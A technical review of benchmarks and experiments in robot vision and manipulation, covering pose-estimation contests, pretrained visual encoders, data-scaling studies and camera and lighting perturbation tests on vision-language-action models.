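BOP (2025) added three datasets of industrial parts, with several camera views of each scene. BOP's leaderboard shows a steep trade-off between accuracy and speed, even for parts in the training images. An October 2025 entry that used several views had an average precision of 0.841 but took 375 seconds per image. An entry that used one view scored 0.702 and took 0.9 seconds.

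A related contest, the Perception Challenge for Bin-Picking, went on to test the best programs on a real robot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation* that, of their own two entries, the one that had scored lower before the robot test did better on the robot.

| Entry | Score on test images | Place on the real robot |
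|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, several views | 0.31 | 1st |
| Another team | 0.32 | 2nd |
| Huang and colleagues, one view | 0.54 | 3rd |

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the score rewarded millimetre precision, while the robot could tolerate larger errors and gained more from a program that found more of the parts. This is plausible given the scoring method, which used ten error limits from 2 mm to 20 mm. Suppose one program finds 60% of the parts with errors below 2 mm, and another finds 90% with errors of 13 mm. Leaving false alarms aside, the precise program scores 0.60, while the other meets only the four limits above 13 mm and scores 0.36. But if the gripper can tolerate errors of 15 mm, the robot can pick 60% of the parts with the precise program and 90% with the other.

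The organisers published only the final ranking, without success rates, so the three entries may have been close. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a robot's vision program by its benchmark score alone.

The same work complicates the lesson of 2020 about synthetic images. Huang and colleagues trained one method on synthetic images of the contest's parts, and it scored 0.309 on an earlier set of test images. FoundationPose, a pretrained method that had never seen those parts, scored 0.581. The methods differ, so training data may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner comparison, they trained a single pretrained method further on the synthetic images, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.768 to 0.745. They attribute this to the difference between the synthetic images and real industrial scenes. They add that even their winning entries were too slow and inaccurate for practical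 industrial use.

*Picking Bins Empty* (2026) likewise reports that error rates in industrial bin-picking remain high despite the progress on BOP, and that clutter, hidden parts and reflections still cause problems. For the 2026 challenge, the host workshop, R6D (2026), announced BOP-Refer, a benchmark for a different problem: locating an object from a description in ordinary language.

### What Sünderhauf and colleagues found missing

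In 2018 Sünderhauf and colleagues argued that image benchmarks leave out much of what a robot needs. They had practical experience of the problem. One of them, Oliver Brock, worked at the Berlin laboratory that won Amazon's 2015 contest, and several others belonged to the Australian centre that won in 2017.

Their main example is the unknown object. Most networks that name objects turn their scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the names they know. If a network gives a picture scores of 4 for mug, 1 for bowl and 0 for plate, the usual formula (called softmax) turns them into

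e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 94%

for mug. If the object is really a candle in a jar, the network has no correct answer available, and the 94% has to go somewhere. A robot that trusts it may pour coffee onto the candle. Sünderhauf and colleagues want networks that can recognise when an object belongs to none of the known categories.

They also want calibrated uncertainty. A network is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This matters when a robot combines several observations. Suppose mug and bowl are equally likely at first, and the network gives 90% confidence to mug on each of two independent looks. Each look gives odds of 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. But if the network is right only 70% of the time when it gives 90%, the true odds are (7/3)², about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The robot would then be wrong in about one of every six or seven such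 cases, although its estimate implied one in about 80.

Finally, a robot can move its camera to see behind an obstacle, or push the obstacle aside. A benchmark of fixed photographs can't test how well a program chooses a better view.

BOP now covers only a small part of this list. The networks haven't been trained on its new objects, but each program receives a model or video of them first, so BOP doesn't test whether a program can recognise a completely unknown object. Programs attach a confidence to each pose, but average precision depends only on the order of these numbers. Halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged, so a badly calibrated program can still win. The 2025 datasets provide several views, but the organisers chose the camera positions. Amazon's contests let robots look again from another angle, and many had a camera on the arm, but the scoring didn't measure the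 benefit of a second look separately.

Sünderhauf and colleagues also criticised reporting performance as a single average, which hides the conditions in which a program fails. They proposed changing one thing at a time, such as an object's rotation or how much of it is visible, and recording where accuracy drops. Researchers have since altered benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs) in much the same way.

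*Humanity's First Exam* addresses a related weakness of averages. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and found that the best five were 96% to 98% accurate on a single try. Given four tries, these five reached 100%, so they were able to solve the problems. But when all four versions of a question had to be right every time, they averaged only 86%, and the lowest score among them was 80.5%. The exam has 136 of these four-version groups, so a typical leading model was unreliable on about 19 of them.

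Visual perception was the source of 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This suggests that a model that misreads a picture often can't correct the mistake by thinking for longer. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. The exam also consists of single questions about fixed images, whereas a robot might resolve some of the same confusions by moving its camera.

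### From a score to a working robot

Even a perfect pose estimate doesn't guarantee a successful grasp. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) tested pose-estimation programs by simulating grasps based on their estimates. BOP's data include each object's exact shape but not the weight and friction that the simulation needed. A full mug can need a different grip from an empty one in the same pose. A robot may also know exactly where every part in a bin lies but be unable to reach any of them without its gripper hitting something, which *Picking Bins Empty* calls a deadlock.

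Most benchmarks also score errors of the same size alike, regardless of their consequences. A 35 mm error gets the same score whether it would make the robot miss a sponge or knock over a wine glass. Amazon's rules deducted 5 points for damage and 12 for a wrong item, but those penalties suited a contest. Most teams planned their picks to maximise their expected score, whereas a warehouse robot has to pick whatever the customer ordered.

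Competitions also rarely show why an entry won. The Berlin team differed from its rivals in its gripper, its arm and its vision program, and any of these may have decided the result. The 2020 comparison of pasted and ray-traced images is more informative because the organisers kept the program the same and changed only its training images.

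## Training experiments: what larger datasets improve

Researchers have run similar controlled comparisons on whole robots, changing the training data or the vision network. Whether more data helps depends on the task and on what the extra data contain.

### Learning to see without robot data

Most robot builders start from a pretrained vision network, called an encoder, because ordinary pictures are much easier to get than recordings of robots at work. Many current encoders were trained without hand-made labels.

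CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists similar if the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar if it doesn't. For N pictures and their N captions, training reduces the error

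L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j. The fraction in brackets is the softmax formula again, which gives the probability the network assigns to the right caption. Suppose a photograph of a mug scores 2 with "a blue mug on a table", 1 with "a bowl of soup" and 0 with "a dog on a beach". The right caption then has a probability of 67%, and the error is 0.41. If training raises its score to 4, the probability rises to 94% and the error falls to 0.07. CLIP adds the same calculation in the other direction, picking the right picture for each caption.

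Self-supervised training needs no text. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides about three quarters of a picture and learns to fill in the missing pixels. Meta's DINO family of encoders uses two copies of a network. Each copy gets a different crop of the same picture, and the first learns to match the output of the second. The second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's, which keeps the target stable.

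### Frozen encoders

Robot researchers first tested many of these encoders frozen, leaving their weights unchanged and training only the policy that used their output. In 2022 Suraj Nair and colleagues trained an encoder called R3M on first-person videos of everyday activities. Across 12 simulated tasks, R3M improved success by over 20% compared with training from scratch, and by over 10% compared with CLIP. MVP, an encoder trained on masked images and published the same year, also did well.

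Nicklas Hansen and colleagues then tried a stronger baseline, a small network trained from scratch on the task's own images and randomly altered copies of them. It was competitive with R3M and MVP, so some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may have come from comparing it with weak baselines. In 2023 another team trained VC-1 on more than 4,000 hours of first-person video. According to the summary in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), more data helped on average but not on every task, and adding variety helped more than adding volume.

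### Recognising a mug and locating it

*Lift, See, Act* (2026) points out that neither CLIP nor DINOv3 is explicitly trained for the three-dimensional reasoning that a robot needs. If a mug moves 3 cm to the left, "a blue mug on a table" is still the right caption, so CLIP's training does little to make the network record the move, though the network may record it anyway.

A typical encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square tiles and produces a list of numbers for each. If the image covers 60 cm of table from side to side, each tile is about 4.3 cm wide. A robot needs to locate the mug's handle more precisely than that to grasp it, so the numbers for a tile must also encode where in the tile the handle is.

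Many earlier comparisons averaged the numbers for all the tiles into a single list, which loses even more detail. Suppose one of the numbers is 1 for tiles that show the mug and 0 for the rest. If the mug fills four of the 196 tiles, the average is about 0.02 wherever the mug stands. In real data, the numbers for each tile also carry some information about its position, so averaging doesn't remove all the position information.

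In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They connected 20 frozen encoders to the same kind of policy and tested them on 24 simulated tasks, half for a humanoid in a kitchen and half for a pair of arms at a table. When they averaged the tiles and retrained the policy, success in the kitchen fell from 32% to 10% with DINOv2 and from 31% to 6% with DINOv3. The table shows results for some of the encoders with all their tiles.

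| Encoder | What it learned from | Kitchen humanoid | Two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | Reconstructing 3D scenes | 35% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised training | 32% | 49% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised training | 31% | 30% |
| SigLIP2 | Captions and self-supervised tasks | 29% | 44% |
| MAE | Masked images | 25% | 27% |
| SigLIP | Captions | 14% | 28% |
| Ordinary image classifier | Category labels | 14% | 19% |
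| CLIP | Captions | 11% | 21% |

The encoders that learned only from captions or labels did badly, as expected from the argument about position. SigLIP2, which is the same size as SigLIP but was trained on additional tasks, did far better. But the kind of training doesn't explain all the results. SPA, another encoder with 3D training, scored only 17% and 12%. VGGT-Ω is also more than ten times the size of CLIP. In the main comparison, Liang and colleagues trained each policy only once.

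Scores on vision benchmarks were a poor guide to success on robot tasks. At matched sizes, DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 1.65 to 6.37 points on ADE20k, a test of segmentation, but it trailed DINOv2 by 1 to 9 points in the kitchen and by 19 to 22 points with the two arms. Accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation with success in the kitchen (0.07) and a weak one with the two arms (0.38). DINOv2 also beat DINOv3 and CLIP on three tasks with a real robot. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), a much smaller comparison, reported mixed results for DINOv3 against an older convolutional encoder. DINOv3 scored 0.90 to the older encoder's 0.80 on one simulated task, but the older encoder succeeded every time on another.

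Fine-tuning, which continues the encoder's training on the robot's own data, helped in all ten cases that Liang and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 1 to 26 percentage points. The largest was for VGGT-Ω, which rose from 50% to 76% with the two arms.

### From more attempts to more rooms

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups built large collections of grasps. Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google used up to 14 robot arms to record about 800,000 attempts in two months. Dex-Net 2.0, at the University of California, Berkeley, used 6.7 million simulated examples. Google's QT-Opt learned from 580,000 real attempts and then succeeded in 96% of its attempts to grasp new objects. These results were strong evidence that a robot could learn from data to grasp unfamiliar objects, but the robots picked from bins in a laboratory, so the experiments showed little about how well they would work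 in unfamiliar rooms.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the rooms as well. People took a hand-held gripper with a camera to 32 places and recorded themselves doing a task with a different object in each. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on its mat, facing forward. In another, it had to tip a capped bottle over a mug and then stand it on a coaster. The policies were tested in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy was running, and scores were divided by the maximum so that a perfect score was 1.

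The mouse task gave the results below. The researchers assumed that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law, and a fit to the six scores gives

1 − S = 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

where S is the score and N is the number of places, each with its own object.

| Places and objects in training | Measured score | Score from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
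| 8 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

According to the curve, each doubling of the number of places multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.68) = 0.62. Reaching a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as the researchers had. That prediction is very uncertain, because the curve gives an impossible negative score for one place and doesn't match the last measured improvement. From 16 places to 32, the measured shortfall fell from 0.21 to 0.08, which is faster than the curve predicts. If it kept falling that fast, far fewer than 1,191 places would be enough. But the score might also level off below 0.99 however many places are added, and six data points are too few to tell.

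Recording more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, the score on the mouse task was 0.66 after 800 demonstrations and 0.63 after 6,400. The researchers therefore recommended using as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with success rates of 87.5% and 90% in new places.

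These results are impressive for so little work, but each policy could do only one short task. The averages also include some poor results. Pouring succeeded 85% of the time overall but only 40% in one of the eight places.

### A hundred homes

The company Physical Intelligence ran a similar experiment with longer household chores. *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. The team trained versions with data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement had to come from more varied locations rather than more data. The team then tested the robots on putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

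In the most informative comparison, a model that had also trained on data from the test homes did about as well as the model trained on 104 other locations. If unfamiliar surroundings were still causing many failures, training in the test homes should have helped. The remaining failures probably had causes that also exist in familiar homes, such as a weak grip or a badly chosen next step. Average scores could still hide some failures that only occur in unfamiliar homes.

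Models trained only on data from homes did much worse than those that also had the wider pretraining, even when that data included recordings from the test homes. In tests with ten trials per chore, removing the recordings of other kinds of robots also lowered performance considerably. Removing pictures and text from the web did not significantly affect performance on the chores, but it did matter when the robot had to pick out an unfamiliar kind of object by name. Physical Intelligence calls the model "far from perfect".

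### Toyota's blind trials

Testing a robot is slow, so many studies run too few trials to measure a modest improvement. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 24% to 76%. With 25 successes in 50 trials, it runs from 37% to 63%.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), tested a policy pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The team fine-tuned the policy on one task at a time and compared it with policies trained only on that task. Operators ran the real trials in random order without knowing which policy they were testing, generally 50 times per task in each condition. TRI's *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports a total of 1,800 real trials and more than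 47,000 simulated ones.

Pretraining made the biggest difference when conditions changed. The pretrained and fine-tuned policy was significantly better on three of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed features such as lighting, textures and camera settings. In each condition, it was also significantly worse on one task.

Pretraining reduced the data needed to learn new tasks. In teaching a real robot to set a breakfast table, the pretrained policy needed only 15% of the demonstrations to outperform a policy trained from scratch on all of them, which never completed the task. Across five complex simulated tasks, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% as much data to match the performance of one trained from scratch. The team also pretrained versions on a quarter or half of its own tasks, and performance rose steadily as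 they added more. When they had plenty of demonstrations of the new task, a smaller pretraining set could be enough.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was usually no better than a policy trained on one task. Even with fine-tuning, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials of a simulated task in which it had to turn a cup upside down. After the tests, the team discovered that it had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly, which may have lowered the results. The team chose tasks hard enough that the robot would fail about half the time, so the comparisons between policies are more meaningful than the success rates.

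### Better seeing or better acting

In the Toyota study, the pretrained policy had learned from more images and more movements, so the improvement could have come from either. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a follow-up by Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), helps separate the two explanations. The team trained 89 policies with different kinds of extra data. One kind had no robot movements, only pictures with questions and answers, for example about where an object is.

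This data made policies significantly better at performing unfamiliar tasks, handling changes in lighting and texture, and following instructions. It made no significant difference on tasks from the training data under normal conditions. The gains must have come from a better understanding of images or language, because the extra data couldn't teach the robot to move. Combined with other useful data, it helped raise success on unfamiliar simulated tasks to 72.6%, an improvement of 36.4% over robot data alone.

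*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* enlarged one part of the policy at a time. On the pouring task in unfamiliar places, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90 as the vision encoder grew. Enlarging the network that generates movements didn't help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from smallest to largest. The largest encoder scored 0.90 only with pretraining and full fine-tuning. It scored 0.00 when frozen and 0.03 when trained from scratch, although a smaller network might have learned more from so few demonstrations.

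To see how fine-tuning changes an encoder, Liang and colleagues trained small networks to predict the robot's next movement and the positions of objects from the encoder's output. After fine-tuning with the two arms, all five encoders led to more successful policies, and the next movement became easier to predict from all five. But object positions became harder to predict from four of them. A policy can therefore improve while its encoder keeps less of a general description of the scene, which may be a problem if the robot later needs to do a different task.

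Precision is difficult for reasons that go beyond vision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm learn to push a square peg into a hole and varied the clearance P, in millimetres. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

log₂ N = m/(P − c) + n

For 50% success, they fitted m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35. With these values, the number of demonstrations needed is about 430 at a clearance of 10 mm, 1,900 at 5 mm and 7,300 at 4 mm. The number grows without limit as the clearance approaches 2.35 mm, so by this fit, no number of demonstrations of the same kind would give 50% success at that clearance.

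That limit depends on the whole system. Adding a wrist camera lowered it, which shows that better visual input can bring improvements that more data can't. But the same form of curve also fitted a task in which the robot rolled a ball at a target and the policy received the exact state of the scene instead of images. Some of the data must therefore be needed for learning to act precisely.

### What thousands of hours bought in 2026

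Several groups have trained robots on far more data than Toyota used. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports success with four dataset sizes on manipulation tests the robots had not practiced.

| Hours of training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

A hundred times as much data reduced the failure rate from 82.9% to 55.9%, so each tenfold increase removed, on average, a little under a fifth of the failures. At that rate, reaching 99% success would take about 20 more tenfold increases, which is impossible. Even at the faster rate of the last increase, it would take about 12. The larger models may also have had more computing time, so the extra data might not account for all of the improvement. Without fine-tuning or better methods, more hours of the same kind of data are therefore unlikely to make a robot reliable enough to leave unattended.

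*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. After fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, the model succeeded in 75% of trials on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. In a separate test with up to 20,000 hours, adding data reduced the model's prediction error more than adding weights did. Model size may matter more once there is enough data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the American company Generalist AI found that models with about a billion weights stopped improving as data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

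Many of these results measure how closely a model's predicted movements match a person's, because testing on real robots takes so long. This measure can be misleading. In the pouring experiments, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning had a lower prediction error than full fine-tuning (0.0049 against 0.006) but also a lower score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). *EgoScale* (2026), however, found that prediction error was strongly predictive of real performance as its data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The measure seems more trustworthy for comparing amounts of data than for comparing training methods.

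### Can anyone collect enough?

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg speaks of a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Language models could use text that already existed (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*), but people have to record most robot data specially. Goldberg notes that eight hours of this tedious work produce only eight hours of data.

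Text that would take 100,000 years to read without a break amounts to about 880 million hours of reading. If 10,000 people each recorded robot data for 2,000 hours a year, they would need 44 years to record that many hours. This is good evidence that robot data is scarce. But an hour of reading and an hour of video contain very different information, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model, so the comparison is a poor way to estimate how much data robots need.

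Generalist AI takes the opposite view in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", based on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. *GEN-1* describes a later model trained on half a million hours, and concedes that the model "does not solve all tasks". The company has shown that it can collect data on this scale, but its main evidence for the value of the data is falling prediction error. Continued improvement with more data would also suggest that data is still a limit.

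Simulation is the cheapest alternative, since a computer can generate scenes and record the position of everything in them. Toyota's team used simulated demonstrations, but its own collection included only 45 hours of them, compared with 478 hours of real ones. Simulated objects still look different from real ones, as in the BOP contests, and behave differently when touched.

Video of people using their hands is much easier to collect than robot data. HubEgo-100K cites a project in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands, compared with 135 an hour with a robot. Training on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data led to a score of 128 points, compared with 74 for three hours of robot data.

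Larger experiments also support this approach. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while increasing human video from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video, but the individual gains are uncertain because each task had only 20 trials. According to *ZEGO* (2026), another model, Dyna-2, raised its average score on 14 real tasks from 20% to 53% when its developers increased the training data from 1,000 hours to a million.

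Human video is limited because human hands differ from robot grippers and most videos don't record the exact movements. In *EgoStudy* (2026), adding video improved predictions of wrist movement more than predictions of finger movement. The evidence conflicts on when human video helps. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that adding it made robots perform worse until there were about 1,000 hours of data, and better after that. Lin and colleagues found almost the reverse, as approximate movements extracted from videos helped only when robot data was scarce. Written descriptions of the same kind of video helped more consistently. The way a model uses human video may therefore matter as much as the number of hours.

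Robots already at work could supply data as a by-product. Dexory, a British company whose robots scan warehouse shelves, told Lichtenberg that it has a layer of data "that no one else has". Dexory sells that data, so it has an interest in making this claim, and images of pallets can't teach a robot to grasp a mug. Its chief executive, Andrei Danescu, argues that the useful data is repetitive, because a model needs to learn how a site changes over time. That may be right for managing a warehouse, but the mouse and pouring experiments suggest that repetition soon stops helping robots learn to handle objects in new places. Picking robots would record real grasps, including failed ones, but mostly from the same shelves and camera positions.

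## Perturbation experiments: changing the camera, the light and the scene

A policy trained only with the camera in one place may come to depend on that place, and a test with the camera still there won't reveal this. In a perturbation experiment, researchers check for such dependence by taking a policy that already does a task well, changing one condition and running the task again without retraining. If performance drops by more than chance would explain, the new condition caused the drop. The drop alone doesn't show whether the policy misread the new image or read it correctly and then moved badly.

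Many of these experiments start from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does 40 short tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A fixed scene camera faces the robot, and many policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models with downloadable weights succeed in 93% to 98% of attempts on LIBERO.

### LIBERO-Plus

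In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. They moved or turned the scene camera, started the arm in a different position, changed the light, replaced the textures of the walls and table, added noise such as blur to the images, rearranged the objects, and reworded the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with an improved method.

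| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's start | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
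| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |

Averaged over the ten models, moving the camera lowered performance by 62 percentage points, and changing the arm's starting position lowered it by 60. New background textures lowered it by 23, and seven of the ten models lost fewer than 18. A new tablecloth changes the colour of many pixels but leaves the mug in the same place in the image. Moving the camera shifts everything in the image and changes which arm movement will bring the gripper to a given point in it.

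When the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with a wrist camera and 79 without one. The wrist camera also reduced the loss when the light changed. But Fei and colleagues never moved the wrist camera, so the policy always had one familiar view. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that shifting a wrist camera by only 3 cm can halve the success rate.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large. The scene camera could move to twice its normal distance, or up to 75 degrees around the scene. But the smaller changes also greatly reduced success rates. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer model π0.5 on the same camera changes without a wrist camera. The model's success rate fell from 91.1% to 45.7% when the camera stayed in place and turned by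 2 to 10 degrees.

A real kitchen can also differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. If two changes acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present:

s(both) = s(first) × s(second) / s(neither)

With OpenVLA-OFT's success rates for camera and noise changes, this gives 59.7 × 76.7/97.1 = 47%. Fei and colleagues ran this model 2,000 times for each pair of changes they tested, and the pairs consistently lowered the success rate more than this rule predicts. Combining the effects of single changes in this way will therefore overestimate a robot's reliability.

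### Memorised positions

When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, the policies' success rates fell almost to zero, so the policies weren't simply replaying recorded movements. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time using the wrist view alone.

Fei and colleagues then split the changes in layout into two kinds. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on the performance of five of the models, including π0. Moving the target object reduced performance much more. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised where the target usually was instead of learning to recognise it.

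The moved-target test doesn't prove this by itself. A policy might correctly locate the soup tin 10 cm further left and still fail because its training never included reaching there. Fei and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. In the suite of object-picking tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one.

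This is to be expected given the training data. If a scene always comes with the same task, a policy can get every training example right without using the instruction. If the soup is always in roughly the same place, the policy also has little need to recognise it.

### Is the pretrained vision at fault?

Most of these models were pretrained on large, varied datasets and then fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations in which the scene camera never moved. LIBERO-Plus may therefore measure the effect of this narrow fine-tuning rather than the quality of the pretrained vision.

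More varied training recovers much of the loss. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts under changed conditions. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. When the arm started in a different position, its success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

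The 92.8% also somewhat overstates the model's robustness, because the same software generated the training and test changes. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model retrained on LIBERO-Plus data and tested on a different set of camera positions succeeded in 88.1% of trials after small shifts but only 42.1% after large ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the pretrained vision more directly. They took a π0.5 policy that succeeded in 48.5% of trials from new viewpoints and froze all its weights. Then they inserted one small correction between the vision encoder and the rest of the network:

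F′ = (1 + γ) × F + β

F is the list of 2,048 numbers that describes one tile of the image. γ and β are also lists of 2,048 numbers, and they are the same for every tile. If γ is 0.2 and β is −0.1 for one of the numbers, a value of 1.0 for that number becomes 1.1 in any tile. With one demonstration per task, adjusting the 4,096 numbers in γ and β raised success to 87.1%. Adjusting 467 million weights across the policy raised it to 90.3%.

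This is strong evidence that the policy had retained the skills for the tasks and that its encoder still captured most of the information it needed, since rescaling the encoder's output can't add missing information. So the objection is at least partly right, and the pretrained vision is better than the LIBERO-Plus results suggest. But a household robot that relied on this method would need new demonstrations of its tasks after a child knocked the camera. Robot builders fine-tune most policies before use, often with a fixed camera, so the weakness matters in practice whichever stage of training causes it.

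### Real cameras

Tests on real robots show the same weakness. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm do five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. They trained π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on demonstrations filmed from five positions, then tested them with the cameras moved up to 15 degrees around the robot's base. Each percentage below comes from 300 trials.

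| Camera moved by | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 35.7% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 14.7% |

For a camera one metre from the base, 5 degrees is a shift of about 9 cm, and 15 degrees is about 26 cm. Someone might move a tripod that far while cleaning. Li, Jiang and colleagues left out the wrist camera, so a robot that has one might cope better.

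Even a small change in camera angle can make a robot miss its target. Suppose a policy treats the view from the moved camera as if it came from the old position, so that it turns every movement by the same angle as the camera. On a 30 cm reach, a 5-degree error puts the gripper 2.6 cm off target, and a 15-degree error puts it 7.8 cm off. The robot can correct some of this by looking again on the way. In a real-robot test by Heo and colleagues, π0.5 typically moved the gripper close to the object but failed to grasp or place it precisely. They ran only ten trials per task, but the failures look like the result of such an error.

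Moving a robot to a new room changes the background and objects, but cameras mounted on the robot keep their positions relative to the arms. This makes the change easier to handle and may help explain π0.5's good results in unfamiliar homes. There is less evidence from real robots about changes in light. LIBERO-Plus varies the colour and direction of simulated light, along with shadows and highlights, but this is a poor substitute for real glare or glass, which can corrupt the sensor's reading before it reaches the policy.

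### Newer models

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested before their own retraining scored 69.6%. VLANeXt's developers chose its design to do well on this benchmark, so its score is weaker evidence of general robustness. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a model trained only on standard LIBERO data also beat earlier models.

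Changes to the camera and the starting position are still the weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks without extra training, and it succeeded in 80.0% of them. Its success rate was 94.9% with changed light and 94.1% with changed backgrounds, but 65.7% with a changed camera and 60.8% with a changed starting position.

Cui and colleagues changed only the robot's hardware and setup. Their 11 changes included moving either camera, wearing down the gripper's pads and running the controller at the wrong speed, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine models, with 500 attempts in each condition. Across the eight models tested on every suite, the pooled success rate fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. Moving the scene camera lowered the success rate the most, to 44.8% at the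 middle level.

Robustness varied widely between models, and a model that was robust to one change was not always robust to another. Averaged over all five levels, π0.5 succeeded in 74.2% of trials with a moved scene camera, while a smaller model called NORA succeeded in 11.6%. But when the wrist camera shifted, π0.5 succeeded in 67.4% of trials and NORA in 84.0%.

Cui and colleagues also gave the policies false readings of the arm's position while the arm moved normally. This made no difference to average success. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, they corrupted the reading completely and success stayed at 97.0%. The policy was apparently getting the arm's position from the images, which would help explain why moving a camera reduces success so much.

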